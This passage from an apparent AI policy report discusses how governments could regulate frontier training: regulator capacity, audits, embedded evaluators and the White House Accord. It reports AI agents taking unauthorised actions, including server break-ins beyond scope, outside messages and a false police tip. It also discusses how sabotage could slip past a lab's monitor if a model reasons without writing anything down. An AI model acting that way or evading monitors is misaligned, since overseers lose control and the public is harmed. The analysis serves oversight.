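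But defenders also look for unknown flaws, to get them fixed. An American researcher might have needed a licence to tell a German company how an intruder could break into its product. *Strict Controls Proposed on the Export of Cybersecurity Items* (2015), from the law firm Pillsbury, pointed out that companies need such tools to test their own defences. Steptoe's *Proposed Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2015) warned that the burden might be prohibitive. Commerce had written that it didn't know what impact the rule would have, and had asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

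After the objections, the department didn't put the proposal into force. The United States went back to the other members, who agreed in December 2017 to exempt technical information exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. A new American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It allows most exports to most countries without a licence, but not if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

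As the sceptic's third premise predicts, the government backed down from the 2015 proposal, which covered what the whole profession did. But the final rule covers largely the same tools, and security companies can accept it because it depends on who receives the tool and whether they have permission to use it. A rule on distillation could work in much the same way.

The delay left the United States without most of the new restrictions for those eight years, though its existing encryption controls already applied to many of the products.

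### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

"Gain of function" is an even more ordinary technique. In a Q&A, the U.S. government (2014) defined it as any change to a biological agent that gives it new or enhanced activity. Scientists often learn what a gene does by altering it and seeing what happens, so a rule against gain of function in this sense would stop much harmless research.

The U.S. government (2014) announced a much narrower restriction on 17 October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories. It paused new federal funding only for work that could reasonably be expected to give influenza, SARS or MERS viruses "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility in mammals via the respiratory route". Computer modelling, work on isolated genes and most monitoring of natural flu could continue. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) first identified 18 projects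 that might fall under the pause, then reviewed the experiments in detail with the scientists running them.

Even so, the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. The government planned to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year, but it took more than three. In December 2017 it began funding such work again, subject to a special review by the health department. Wolinetz (2024) told the Senate that the government had been re-examining and revising its oversight of risky biology for more than twenty years.

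The latest version came out in July 2026. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) explains that it replaces the earlier policies, which relied mainly on lists of pathogens, with a definition based on outcomes. Federal agencies may not fund "dangerous" gain-of-function research on any biological agent. Research counts as dangerous if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of several listed results, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and if it could have significant negative consequences for society. According to the U.S. government's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), agencies can fund borderline projects only after an independent body confirms that they don't meet the definition.

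American policy has therefore moved from a short, specific list to a broad principle, much as American nuclear regulation did. The list was easy to apply, but it didn't cover an equally dangerous experiment on a fourth kind of virus. The new definition does, though someone now has to judge what "significant" and "substantial" mean.

Scientists disagree about whether this is an improvement. The American Society for Microbiology says the categories are so broad that stopping the research in them would leave the country less able to deal with outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, supports the policy and welcomes case-by-case review of the grey areas because no list could cover everything biologists might try. But he notes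 that the policy leaves some important terms undefined, including which countries and organisations are "of concern".

The policy is less strict about computer work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that purely computational biology is mostly still allowed and that a White House office will lead a group to monitor how AI is changing the field.

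### How the drafters narrowed the rules

The revised hacking rules exempt people who are fixing flaws, and the 2026 biology policy doesn't ban developing essential medicines. Exemptions like these work well if an outsider can check the purpose. A network's owner can confirm that it hired someone to attack its systems, but it is much harder to confirm that a change to a training run was made for safety.

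The Clean Air Act has an exemption from technique rules that doesn't depend on purpose. Where measuring emissions isn't practicable, the EPA can require particular equipment or working practices instead of limiting emissions. But it must let a plant use another method if the plant shows that the method reduces emissions at least as much. A ban on calculating rewards from a model's chain of thought could have a similar clause, which would allow such rewards but put the burden on the lab to prove that its model remained at least as easy to monitor.

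**Technical consultation.** The timing of consultation seems to matter a great deal. When the Commerce Department asked security companies about its proposal in 2015, 41 countries had already agreed on the wording. Pillsbury noted that the department had to implement the agreement, so fixing a mistake in the wording meant reopening an international negotiation. The 2014 pause on virus research committed the government to much less. An advisory board was to draft recommendations, and the national academies were to hold conferences where other scientists could criticise them, before the government wrote a permanent policy.

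NIH consulted even earlier for a separate reform of its laboratory safety rules. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) says the agency held six regional listening sessions before publishing a draft, then gave the public two months to comment. The draft would extend the rules to all biohazards but reduce the paperwork for low-risk work, so scientists who do such work have a reason to help write the rules.

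A regulator can use a broad definition if it has time to review the doubtful cases one by one. NIH could do this with 18 virus research projects, but a customs office couldn't do it with every email about a software flaw. Case-by-case review would also be practical for AI because there are only a few labs, though an average across so few would be unreliable.

The order against Fable 5 took effect at once, whereas safety rules usually give companies time to comply. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets compliance dates for existing plants. If it later adds a standard for the risk that remains, it can give a plant up to two more years to install equipment, as long as the plant protects people from imminent danger in the meantime. A company that starts building after the EPA proposes a rule can follow the proposed version for three years if the final version is stricter.

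For AI, a legislature could apply a rule on training only to runs that begin after a certain date. Labs could then keep their finished models, which would remove much of the pressure on officials to waive the rule. The condition about imminent danger is also worth copying. Under it, a lab that needed a year to fix a weakness might have to limit who could use the model in the meantime.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

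The virus policies are conditions on federal funding. A scientist who breaks the 2026 policy can lose that funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, but the policy doesn't yet cover privately funded research. Frontier labs spend private money, so a government that wanted to stop a training technique would need a law forbidding it.

The 2014 pause was also narrower, affecting perhaps 18 projects while most biologists carried on as before. A pause on rewarding models for their answers would affect every frontier lab, so a ban on unlimited latent reasoning would be a closer parallel to the 2014 pause.

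AI also moves much faster. The virus policy took three years and the hacking rules took eight, while a frontier lab can finish several models in a few months. A definition that took three years to write might describe a technique nobody uses any more. Pausing first and consulting afterwards, as the government did in 2014, avoids leaving a dangerous practice unrestricted for that long. But the pause is only bearable if it is narrow, and officials would have to define it before consulting anyone.

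Biologists can also say more about an experiment in advance. The 2014 pause covered work that scientists could "reasonably" expect to make a virus more dangerous, and they could usually discuss that risk from the experimental plan. An AI lab's training plan is a much poorer guide to the finished model. Even OpenAI couldn't fully explain Astra's control over its written reasoning.

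## What a regulator must know and be able to do

The US government knew quite a lot about Fable 5 when it restricted the model, which counts against the sceptic's fourth premise, that regulators lack the technical knowledge to write a narrow rule. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, seems to have tested Fable days before the restriction, although Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the results had little apparent influence on the decision.

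Regulatory capacity has several parts, and most governments have some but lack others. A government can therefore know enough and still regulate badly, or have strong legal powers but nobody able to use them.

### The parts of regulatory capacity

A regulator needs legal authority to demand information, because a lab probably won't volunteer everything that might embarrass it. It also needs access to the models and training records, because a lab can answer honestly and still be wrong. Anthropic, for example, accidentally exposed some of its models' reasoning during training, and until it discovered the error, it would have given wrong answers about this in good faith. An inspector with the training logs might have found the error sooner.

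The regulator's staff must also understand the evidence they examine. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking may count the task as a success even if the agent made a huge mistake along the way. To find the mistake, someone has to go through all the agent's steps.

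Testing takes computing power too. A tester can often run a model on the lab's servers, but then the lab may see the test questions and train the next model on them. A regulator that wants to keep its tests secret may need its own machines. Even American intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The White House approved $9 billion for new chips, but Congress still had to agree.

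The other requirements are less technical. A regulator has to work fast enough to finish a review while the model still matters. It has to pay well enough to attract people the labs also want, and keep them long enough to learn the job. It also needs enough independence to report results that the lab or the government would rather not hear.

A regulator that tested every internal model at five labs would need roughly 24 testers, at a cost of $12 million a year. This assumes that each lab trains about nine models a year, based on the three unreleased models Anthropic finished training between July and October. It also assumes that each of the resulting 45 tests takes four people six weeks, that each tester works 45 weeks a year, and that each costs $500,000 a year for pay, computing and overheads.

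These figures are invented, except for the number of Anthropic's models. Still, $12 million is a small sum for a national government, though it is more than the regular annual budget of the American centre that does this work.

### Which rules need which skills

To enforce a ban on unlimited latent reasoning, inspectors need a right to see designs and code. They would read the description of the network to see whether it allows such reasoning, then confirm that the lab trained and runs the network as described. A good machine-learning engineer could do most of this with very little computing power. Getting legal access before the training run starts is harder.

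Enforcing a ban on calculating rewards from the chain of thought would take similar people, but they would read the code that computes the reward. A lab may have too many training runs to check by hand, so the regulator would probably rely on an automated search like OpenAI's. The regulator could test the search by planting a few violations in old records and seeing whether the search finds them.

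To enforce an outcome rule, a regulator needs less access to the lab's secrets but much more skill in elicitation. A tester who spends an afternoon on standard prompts could get the opposite result from one who spends a month fine-tuning the same model and building tools for it. If the regulator's testers are less skilled than the attackers the rule is supposed to stop, a pass is very little evidence that those attackers would fail. The regulator also needs to test versions with some safeguards turned off, or it can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous capability or the safeguards are blocking it.

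Process rules require someone who can tell a sound safety argument from a weak one, even though they look easier to enforce because the lab does most of the work. For example, a lab might argue that real sabotage is unlikely to go unnoticed because its monitor caught 98 of 100 planted acts of sabotage. A reviewer without technical training could confirm that the lab ran the test and that 98 is the right number, but might not be able to judge whether the result supports the lab's conclusion.

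A better reviewer would ask who wrote the 100 acts of sabotage, because those that engineers invented in a week may be much easier to spot than what the model would come up with. She would also ask whether the lab uses the same monitor in its daily work, and what the two acts it missed had in common. If the model could do both without writing anything down, the 98 per cent detection rate would be misleading. This reviewer needs nearly as much expertise as someone designing the test, but less time and computing power.

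Deciding which companies a rule covers takes the least technical knowledge, since an accountant can check a company's spending on research. Enforcing a rule against deceptive distillation mostly takes fraud investigators, because the evidence is accounts, payments and internet addresses.

The fourth premise is therefore a serious objection to a demanding outcome test, and to a process rule if the regulator intends to reject bad arguments. It is a much weaker objection to a narrow architecture ban, where the main obstacle is access.

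### CAISSI and the NSA

CAISI, part of the standards institute NIST, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, after the Trump administration replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre gets $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

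In July, Transformer put the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan spread over two years. UK AISI, its British counterpart, had almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press leaves out the loan and puts the American budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British one. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

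The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

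Transformer describes the staff as some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. As of July they were still testing frontier models, but no lab or federal agency has any legal duty to act on what they find. The sceptic is right that the American regulator is in a poor position, but a lack of expertise seems to be one of its smaller problems.

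The National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects government networks, has a more powerful role. Under Executive Order 14409, its director sets a classified threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch an error when the same official writes the standard and applies it.

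Developers can still refuse to take part. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wants "access to all the models", according to Executive Gov's *Tim Kosiba*, but he didn't say whether any developer had given it a model before release. A separate directive tells defence and intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their staff quickly, so the NSA would be both a tester and a customer. That might improve its testing, because staff who use a model for hacking will learn what it can do, but it also gives the agency a reason to want the model finished.

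The White House has excluded models with publicly available weights from the testing programme. This is odd on safety grounds, because nobody can recall such a model once it is released, so only a test before release can change the outcome.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK institute has no direct regulatory powers either, so it depends on the labs' cooperation. It seems to have used that cooperation well. Transformer points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

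That comparison may be unfair to the Americans, whose findings could be secret or missing from the companies' reports. UK AISI's tests of Astra are better evidence of what a well-funded institute can do. They measured how well the model could reason without writing and how well it could control what it did write, and a regulator enforcing a monitorability rule would need results of this kind.

The institute also has influence inside the British government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to other regulators' work, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. But it couldn't have stopped OpenAI from releasing Astra. If a lab stopped cooperating, the institute's skilled staff would have nothing to test before release.

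### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office has the opposite mix of strengths. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

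The office began using these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) had already reported the requests by then.

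In one set of requests, the Commission asked companies about the security of their models, independent evaluations, and how they monitor their models after release. The recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models, though the Commission hasn't named them. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

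It isn't entirely clear how much force these first requests had. Mondaq describes requests of this kind as legally binding, but Mätzler notes that the office titled them "Simple request for information". For AI systems, which the Act treats separately from models, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) calls the requests a step before any formal investigation.

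These are sensible opening questions. The office didn't need to know much about training to ask them, but it will need to know much more to judge the answers. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its enforcement work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Advisers can help interpret a lab's answers, but full-time staff have to run the evaluations and build a case. In 2025 the drafters of the EU code wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit, and it isn't clear how close the office has come to that number.

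The Commission has also opened a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. Both could bring in information with little effort from the regulator. An engineer who knows that her lab trained against the chain of thought can save an inspector months of searching, if she feels safe reporting it.

| Body | Can it compel a lab? | How it gets access to models | Output by the end of 2026 |
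|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | No | Voluntary agreements | Incident guidance, but its model assessments stopped appearing in June |
| UK AISI | No | The labs' cooperation | Findings that appear in the labs' own safety reports |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Legal powers to demand documents and evaluate models | First requests for information |
| NSA (US) | Not under the executive order | Voluntary early access for up to 30 days | Classified testing, and a share in the incident guidance |

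An effective regulator would combine the AI Office's powers with UK AISI's testers, and no government has yet put the two in one body.

### Defining an incident without defining a technique

CAISSI helped write October's ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents, despite the halt on publishing its model assessments. The practices draw partly on the centre's own tests of frontier models, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They are some of the best evidence of what even a small technical body can contribute to a rule.

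The central definition covers control incidents, in which an agent compromises its operator's controls without being told to. National Law Review explains that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas the computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders, so a control incident doesn't have to involve hacking.

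If a lab tells an agent to break into a practice server and the agent also breaks into a hospital's server, that is a control incident, regardless of whether the lab trained the agent with reinforcement learning or whether the network loops. If the agent tried to break into the hospital's server but a gateway blocked it, the event might be a near-miss, which the agencies define as one that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

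This definition depends on the limits the operator sets, so a lab that gives its agents vague instructions and few restrictions might record fewer incidents. The agencies partly address this by counting implicit policies as well as explicit ones, and by asking operators to define each agent's permitted scope in advance. A law based on these practices would have to require operators to define that scope.

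TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, also objects that the definition leaves out agents that an attacker tricked with a hidden instruction. Leaving them out makes sense for someone studying when agents disobey their operators, but the distinction doesn't matter to a company whose data the agent stole. Both categories can overlap with ordinary cybersecurity incidents, though, and existing reporting duties still apply to those.

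The article also shows how slowly information can reach the people who need it. It counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions that four labs disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. A duty to report within a few days would have helped Australia only if OpenAI already knew about the breach, and it could not have helped with the false tip until Anthropic found it, so the practices on monitoring matter as much as those on reporting.

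The most valuable practice for investigators may be preserving evidence. Labs should keep tamper-resistant logs, records of the agent's reasoning and rejected actions, and, where necessary, snapshots of the model's weights. Without these, even a regulator with expert staff would have to rely on the lab's account of what happened.

One practice even covers training. It calls for a lab to recover from an incident during a training run without reinforcing the behaviour or making future misbehaviour harder to detect. The agencies don't say which training methods meet this standard. The restriction depends on the training's effect, much like the EU's ban on manipulative techniques, but so far it is only advice.

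The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. A court deciding whether a lab was careless could point to them, as the court in the tug case pointed to the tugs with working radios. NIST also plans to update its main guidance on incident response for AI and to work out what logs and evidence investigators need, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

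### Political use of technical bodies

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that officials could change or suppress a finding to please the industry. An administration that dislikes a company could also ask for a finding against it.

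Other people think the arrangement might give the centre more prominence and money. The British example gives them some support, because UK AISI's influence seems to come partly from its closeness to the prime minister's office. But it matters more whether a technical body can publish results its political superiors don't like. UK AISI's findings regularly appear in the labs' safety reports, where a minister would find it hard to suppress them. CAISSI's assessments no longer appear at all, so outsiders couldn't tell if someone had interfered with them.

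Some secrecy is reasonable for tests of hacking ability. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argues that treating model safety as a matter of national security gives the executive branch too much discretion and neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, similarly suggests using a national laboratory or research centre to help choose what to measure.

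Such assessors would be well protected from pressure by the labs, but less so from pressure by the government, which pays for them. A statute requiring publication of at least a summary of each assessment would help, as would a fixed term for CAISSI's director.

### Money, pay and hiring

Research centres could also help with hiring. Their employees aren't civil servants, so federal pay scales don't apply to them, and a centre can lend the government a team that would take a year to recruit. But the government's own staff may learn less. An agency that contracts out all its technical work eventually has trouble telling whether that work is good.

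A government can also hire such people directly if it pays enough, as the UK has shown. CAISSI would struggle to do this with $10 million. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would raise the centre's budget to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed the committee to authorise. It would also write the centre's role into law, which would make the centre harder for an administration to abolish and perhaps make recruitment easier. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this money the centre could do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better".

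The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for CAISSI, giving it slightly more funding than its British counterpart. It would also move the centre out of NIST and have it license private auditors. By July the draft had run into trouble over a provision limiting state laws. Some legislators have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and experience with national security work. They worry that the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth could conflict with safety testing.

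None of this would matter much if the centre had no legal powers. A $100 million institute without them would be an improvement, but, like UK AISI, it would still depend on the labs for access.

### Expertise first or rules first

People who want regulators to build expertise before making rules can cite the Commerce Department's 2015 proposal on hacking tools, which the department published while admitting that it didn't know what the effects would be. A regulator that has tested models for a few years is less likely to make that mistake. UK AISI has also shown that a government can build expertise without passing a law.

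The argument for making rules first is that regulators need access to labs to gain expertise. They can't learn how labs train their models from published papers alone, and a lab that shares its records voluntarily can stop when they become embarrassing. A legal deadline also gives a government a reason to hire. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and gave the AI Office two years to prepare for enforcement. A deadline doesn't guarantee enough staff, and the office was still badly short of people in 2025, but it was asking frontier labs about their security three weeks after its powers began.

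Schuett and colleagues would do both at once. This seems right for most rules, because the powers a regulator needs first are also the easiest to write into law. A legislature can require labs to keep training records and show them to inspectors without knowing how much looping is dangerous. Those records would later help it decide whether to limit looping and where to set the limit.

In the United States, politics may determine the order. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks a strong AI bill could pass the new Congress but not survive a presidential veto. An override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and the Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. He suggests putting money for CAISSI into a spending bill that the president would find very hard to veto.

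Congress can also question the labs without passing a law. OpenAI says it has evidence that looping did little harm to monitorability, and Wiblin wants Congress to ask about every experiment behind that claim. Witnesses would answer under oath, so a hearing could supply some of the information that CAISSI has no power to demand. Congress would still need people like CAISSI's staff to judge whether the experiments were sound.

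Wiblin expects that a major accident would make Congress far more willing to act, but warns that many legislators would know little about AI. He thinks the public campaign would probably settle on a simple demand, such as banning superintelligence. Legislators in a hurry would probably write the kind of broad ban the sceptic describes, unless someone had already drafted and tested a narrower one.

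## Auditors, embedded evaluators and industry self-regulation

A government that can't hire enough AI experts could have private ones inspect the labs, much as private accountants check company accounts. It would then need only enough staff to judge the inspectors' work. This would partly answer the sceptic's fourth premise, that regulators lack the technical knowledge to draw a narrow line. But private inspectors mostly help enforce a rule, and someone still has to decide what the rule requires.

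The four main ways to borrow such expertise are annual audits, state-recognised verifiers, evaluators who work inside the labs, and an industry-run regulator.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has the first American law that requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

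The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor needs technical expertise in frontier safety and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit report.

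Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) says it covers the Act's section on safety frameworks, while Skadden says it covers the developer's internal controls and all its obligations under the Act. Crowell & Moring goes further, saying auditors will examine the risks of the models themselves. An auditor wouldn't have to check whether a lab reported its incidents on time under the narrowest reading, but would have to judge how dangerous a model is under the broadest.

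If the audit mainly covers the framework, it compares a lab's conduct with the lab's own promises. Suppose Lab A promises to test new models for hacking ability "as appropriate", while Lab B promises 200 hours of testing for every model. Lab A then spends 10 hours on a model and Lab B spends 150. The auditor would have to report that Lab B broke its promise, but might find nothing wrong at Lab A. The Act limits this problem by listing subjects that a framework must address, but Lab A can still keep the wording vague.

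Even so, the audits could find things that published documents don't reveal. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to show that the processes work. For instance, an auditor who checked OpenAI's training records might have found the runs that broke its policy against grading the chain of thought.

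An annual audit is slow for this industry, though. If a lab trains nine models a year, it may replace several before the auditor reports. The penalties are also small. The state's attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. That is at most 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest developer that has to hire an auditor, and far less for the biggest labs.

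### Verifiers that a state recognises

Illinois leaves each developer to find a qualified auditor, but a state could keep a list of acceptable ones. California's AB 1405 takes the simplest approach, a public register run by a state agency, where AI auditors enrol and people can report auditors' misconduct. A register makes auditors easier to trace but doesn't show that they are competent.

SB 813, as introduced in California in 2025, would have gone further by having the attorney general designate private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. A certified developer could then have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

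That defence would have given labs a strong reason to seek certification without forcing them to. But if several organisations could issue certificates, labs might choose the most lenient one, and the organisations might compete by lowering their standards. The attorney general could withdraw a lax organisation's designation, but would first need to recognise that it was lax. One test would be to give every organisation the same model with a known flaw and see which ones noticed it.

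The draft Great American AI Act would require the independent audits of frontier systems that De Mooy mentions and have CAISSI license private auditors. The Cato Institute prefers to let labs choose any auditor, because it thinks licensing would bring the usual problems of government-run schemes. This worry is reasonable, since a slow licensing office could leave nobody to do the audits. But without any form of approval, the state would have little protection against a lab hiring an auditor who rarely finds problems.

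### Evaluators inside the lab

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators have more time than auditors who arrive once a year. They can see what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm and follow up on something odd that wasn't in the plan.

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best available example of what this access can reveal. It showed outsiders how quickly the company was training new models, which matters a great deal to anyone drafting a waiting period. But METR's staff didn't have the model architectures, so they couldn't have checked compliance with a ban on latent reasoning. Readers also have to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

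OpenAI's pilot with four assessors began more recently, and the company doesn't have to act on what they find. Either company could also end its arrangement, so an evaluator who expects to be shut out after a harsh report has a reason to write a gentler one. But a lab that expelled its evaluators would attract a lot of attention.

Outside experts can also investigate after an accident, as METR and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face attack, both publishing reports in August. This work is easier than a general audit in one respect, because the investigators know that something went wrong and can work backwards from it. However, they depend on the lab's records of what its agents did and wrote. They can check whether those records are consistent, but missing records are much harder to detect. The victim's logs help because the lab doesn't control them.

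A law could deal with some of these limits by requiring labs to preserve their records and giving evaluators a right of access that the lab can't withdraw. It could also let evaluators report a serious danger directly to the government. They would then be closer to the resident inspectors that Schuett and colleagues had in mind, even if a private organisation employed them.

### An industry regulator like FINRA

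American stockbrokers have a private regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. The firms' fees pay for much of its work. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

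A similar body for AI could match the labs' salaries, since its staff wouldn't be civil servants. It could also update a jailbreak test every few months without waiting for a legislature. The Frontier Model Forum already does some of the technical work, such as developing a framework for rating jailbreaks, but membership is voluntary and labs have no legal duty to follow its advice.

The comparison with FINRA is weaker on discipline. FINRA has about 3,000 member firms and can expel one without much effect on the market. An AI regulator might have seven members. If they paid equally, expelling one would cut the regulator's budget by a seventh, and it could also take a product away from millions of people. The regulator would need smaller penalties that it was willing to use, such as restricting one use of a model until the lab fixed a problem.

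The government would still need its own experts. If the labs proposed a weak rule on monitorability, somebody at the supervising agency would have to recognise that it was weak and reject it. That would take fewer people than inspecting every lab, but they would have to be nearly as skilled as inspectors.

### The White House Accord

The United States has so far chosen a much looser form of self-regulation. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of controls and audits:

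- The company has "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

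This structure is sensible and resembles how large companies oversee their accounts. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't set a common testing method or create a government-appointed auditor. The words "as intended" also give the company much discretion. A monitor that misses half of all dangerous behaviour could be operating as intended if the company never intended it to catch more.

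Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with agreements negotiated by CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The writer, who used to negotiate them, objects that the companies only "believe" each of them "should" implement the four layers. A government lawyer would have insisted on "will" or "shall". The accord uses "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and set standards.

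This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the accord's closing lines say that each company is "committed to doing this". The bigger problem is that nobody can say when internal controls stop being "robust".

The voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden administration were more detailed. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised internal and external attempts to break their models, covering risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They intended those promises to last until regulations covered much the same issues. More than three years later, Congress still hadn't passed such rules for frontier models. The new accord also states that it may make sense to write its steps into law "over time", but sets no date.

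**Dates without penalties.** The government made the accord more specific at a meeting with the six companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports these dates from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how they will put internal controls in place |
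| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates are an improvement because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditor may start work a month before the company has standards to audit. The standards are also "internal", so the six companies could end up with six different sets.

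The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a date. The Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce it by acting against companies that break public promises. Such a case would be much easier to bring over a missing auditor than over controls that weren't robust enough. Cato also asks whether a company that passes its audit would be safe from government action, which the accord doesn't settle.

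In October, Trump named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that has no authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and the national cyber director jointly run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a vice chair, is building a system through which labs would warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

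The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks at its first meeting but didn't discuss new laws or rules. The leaders also warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

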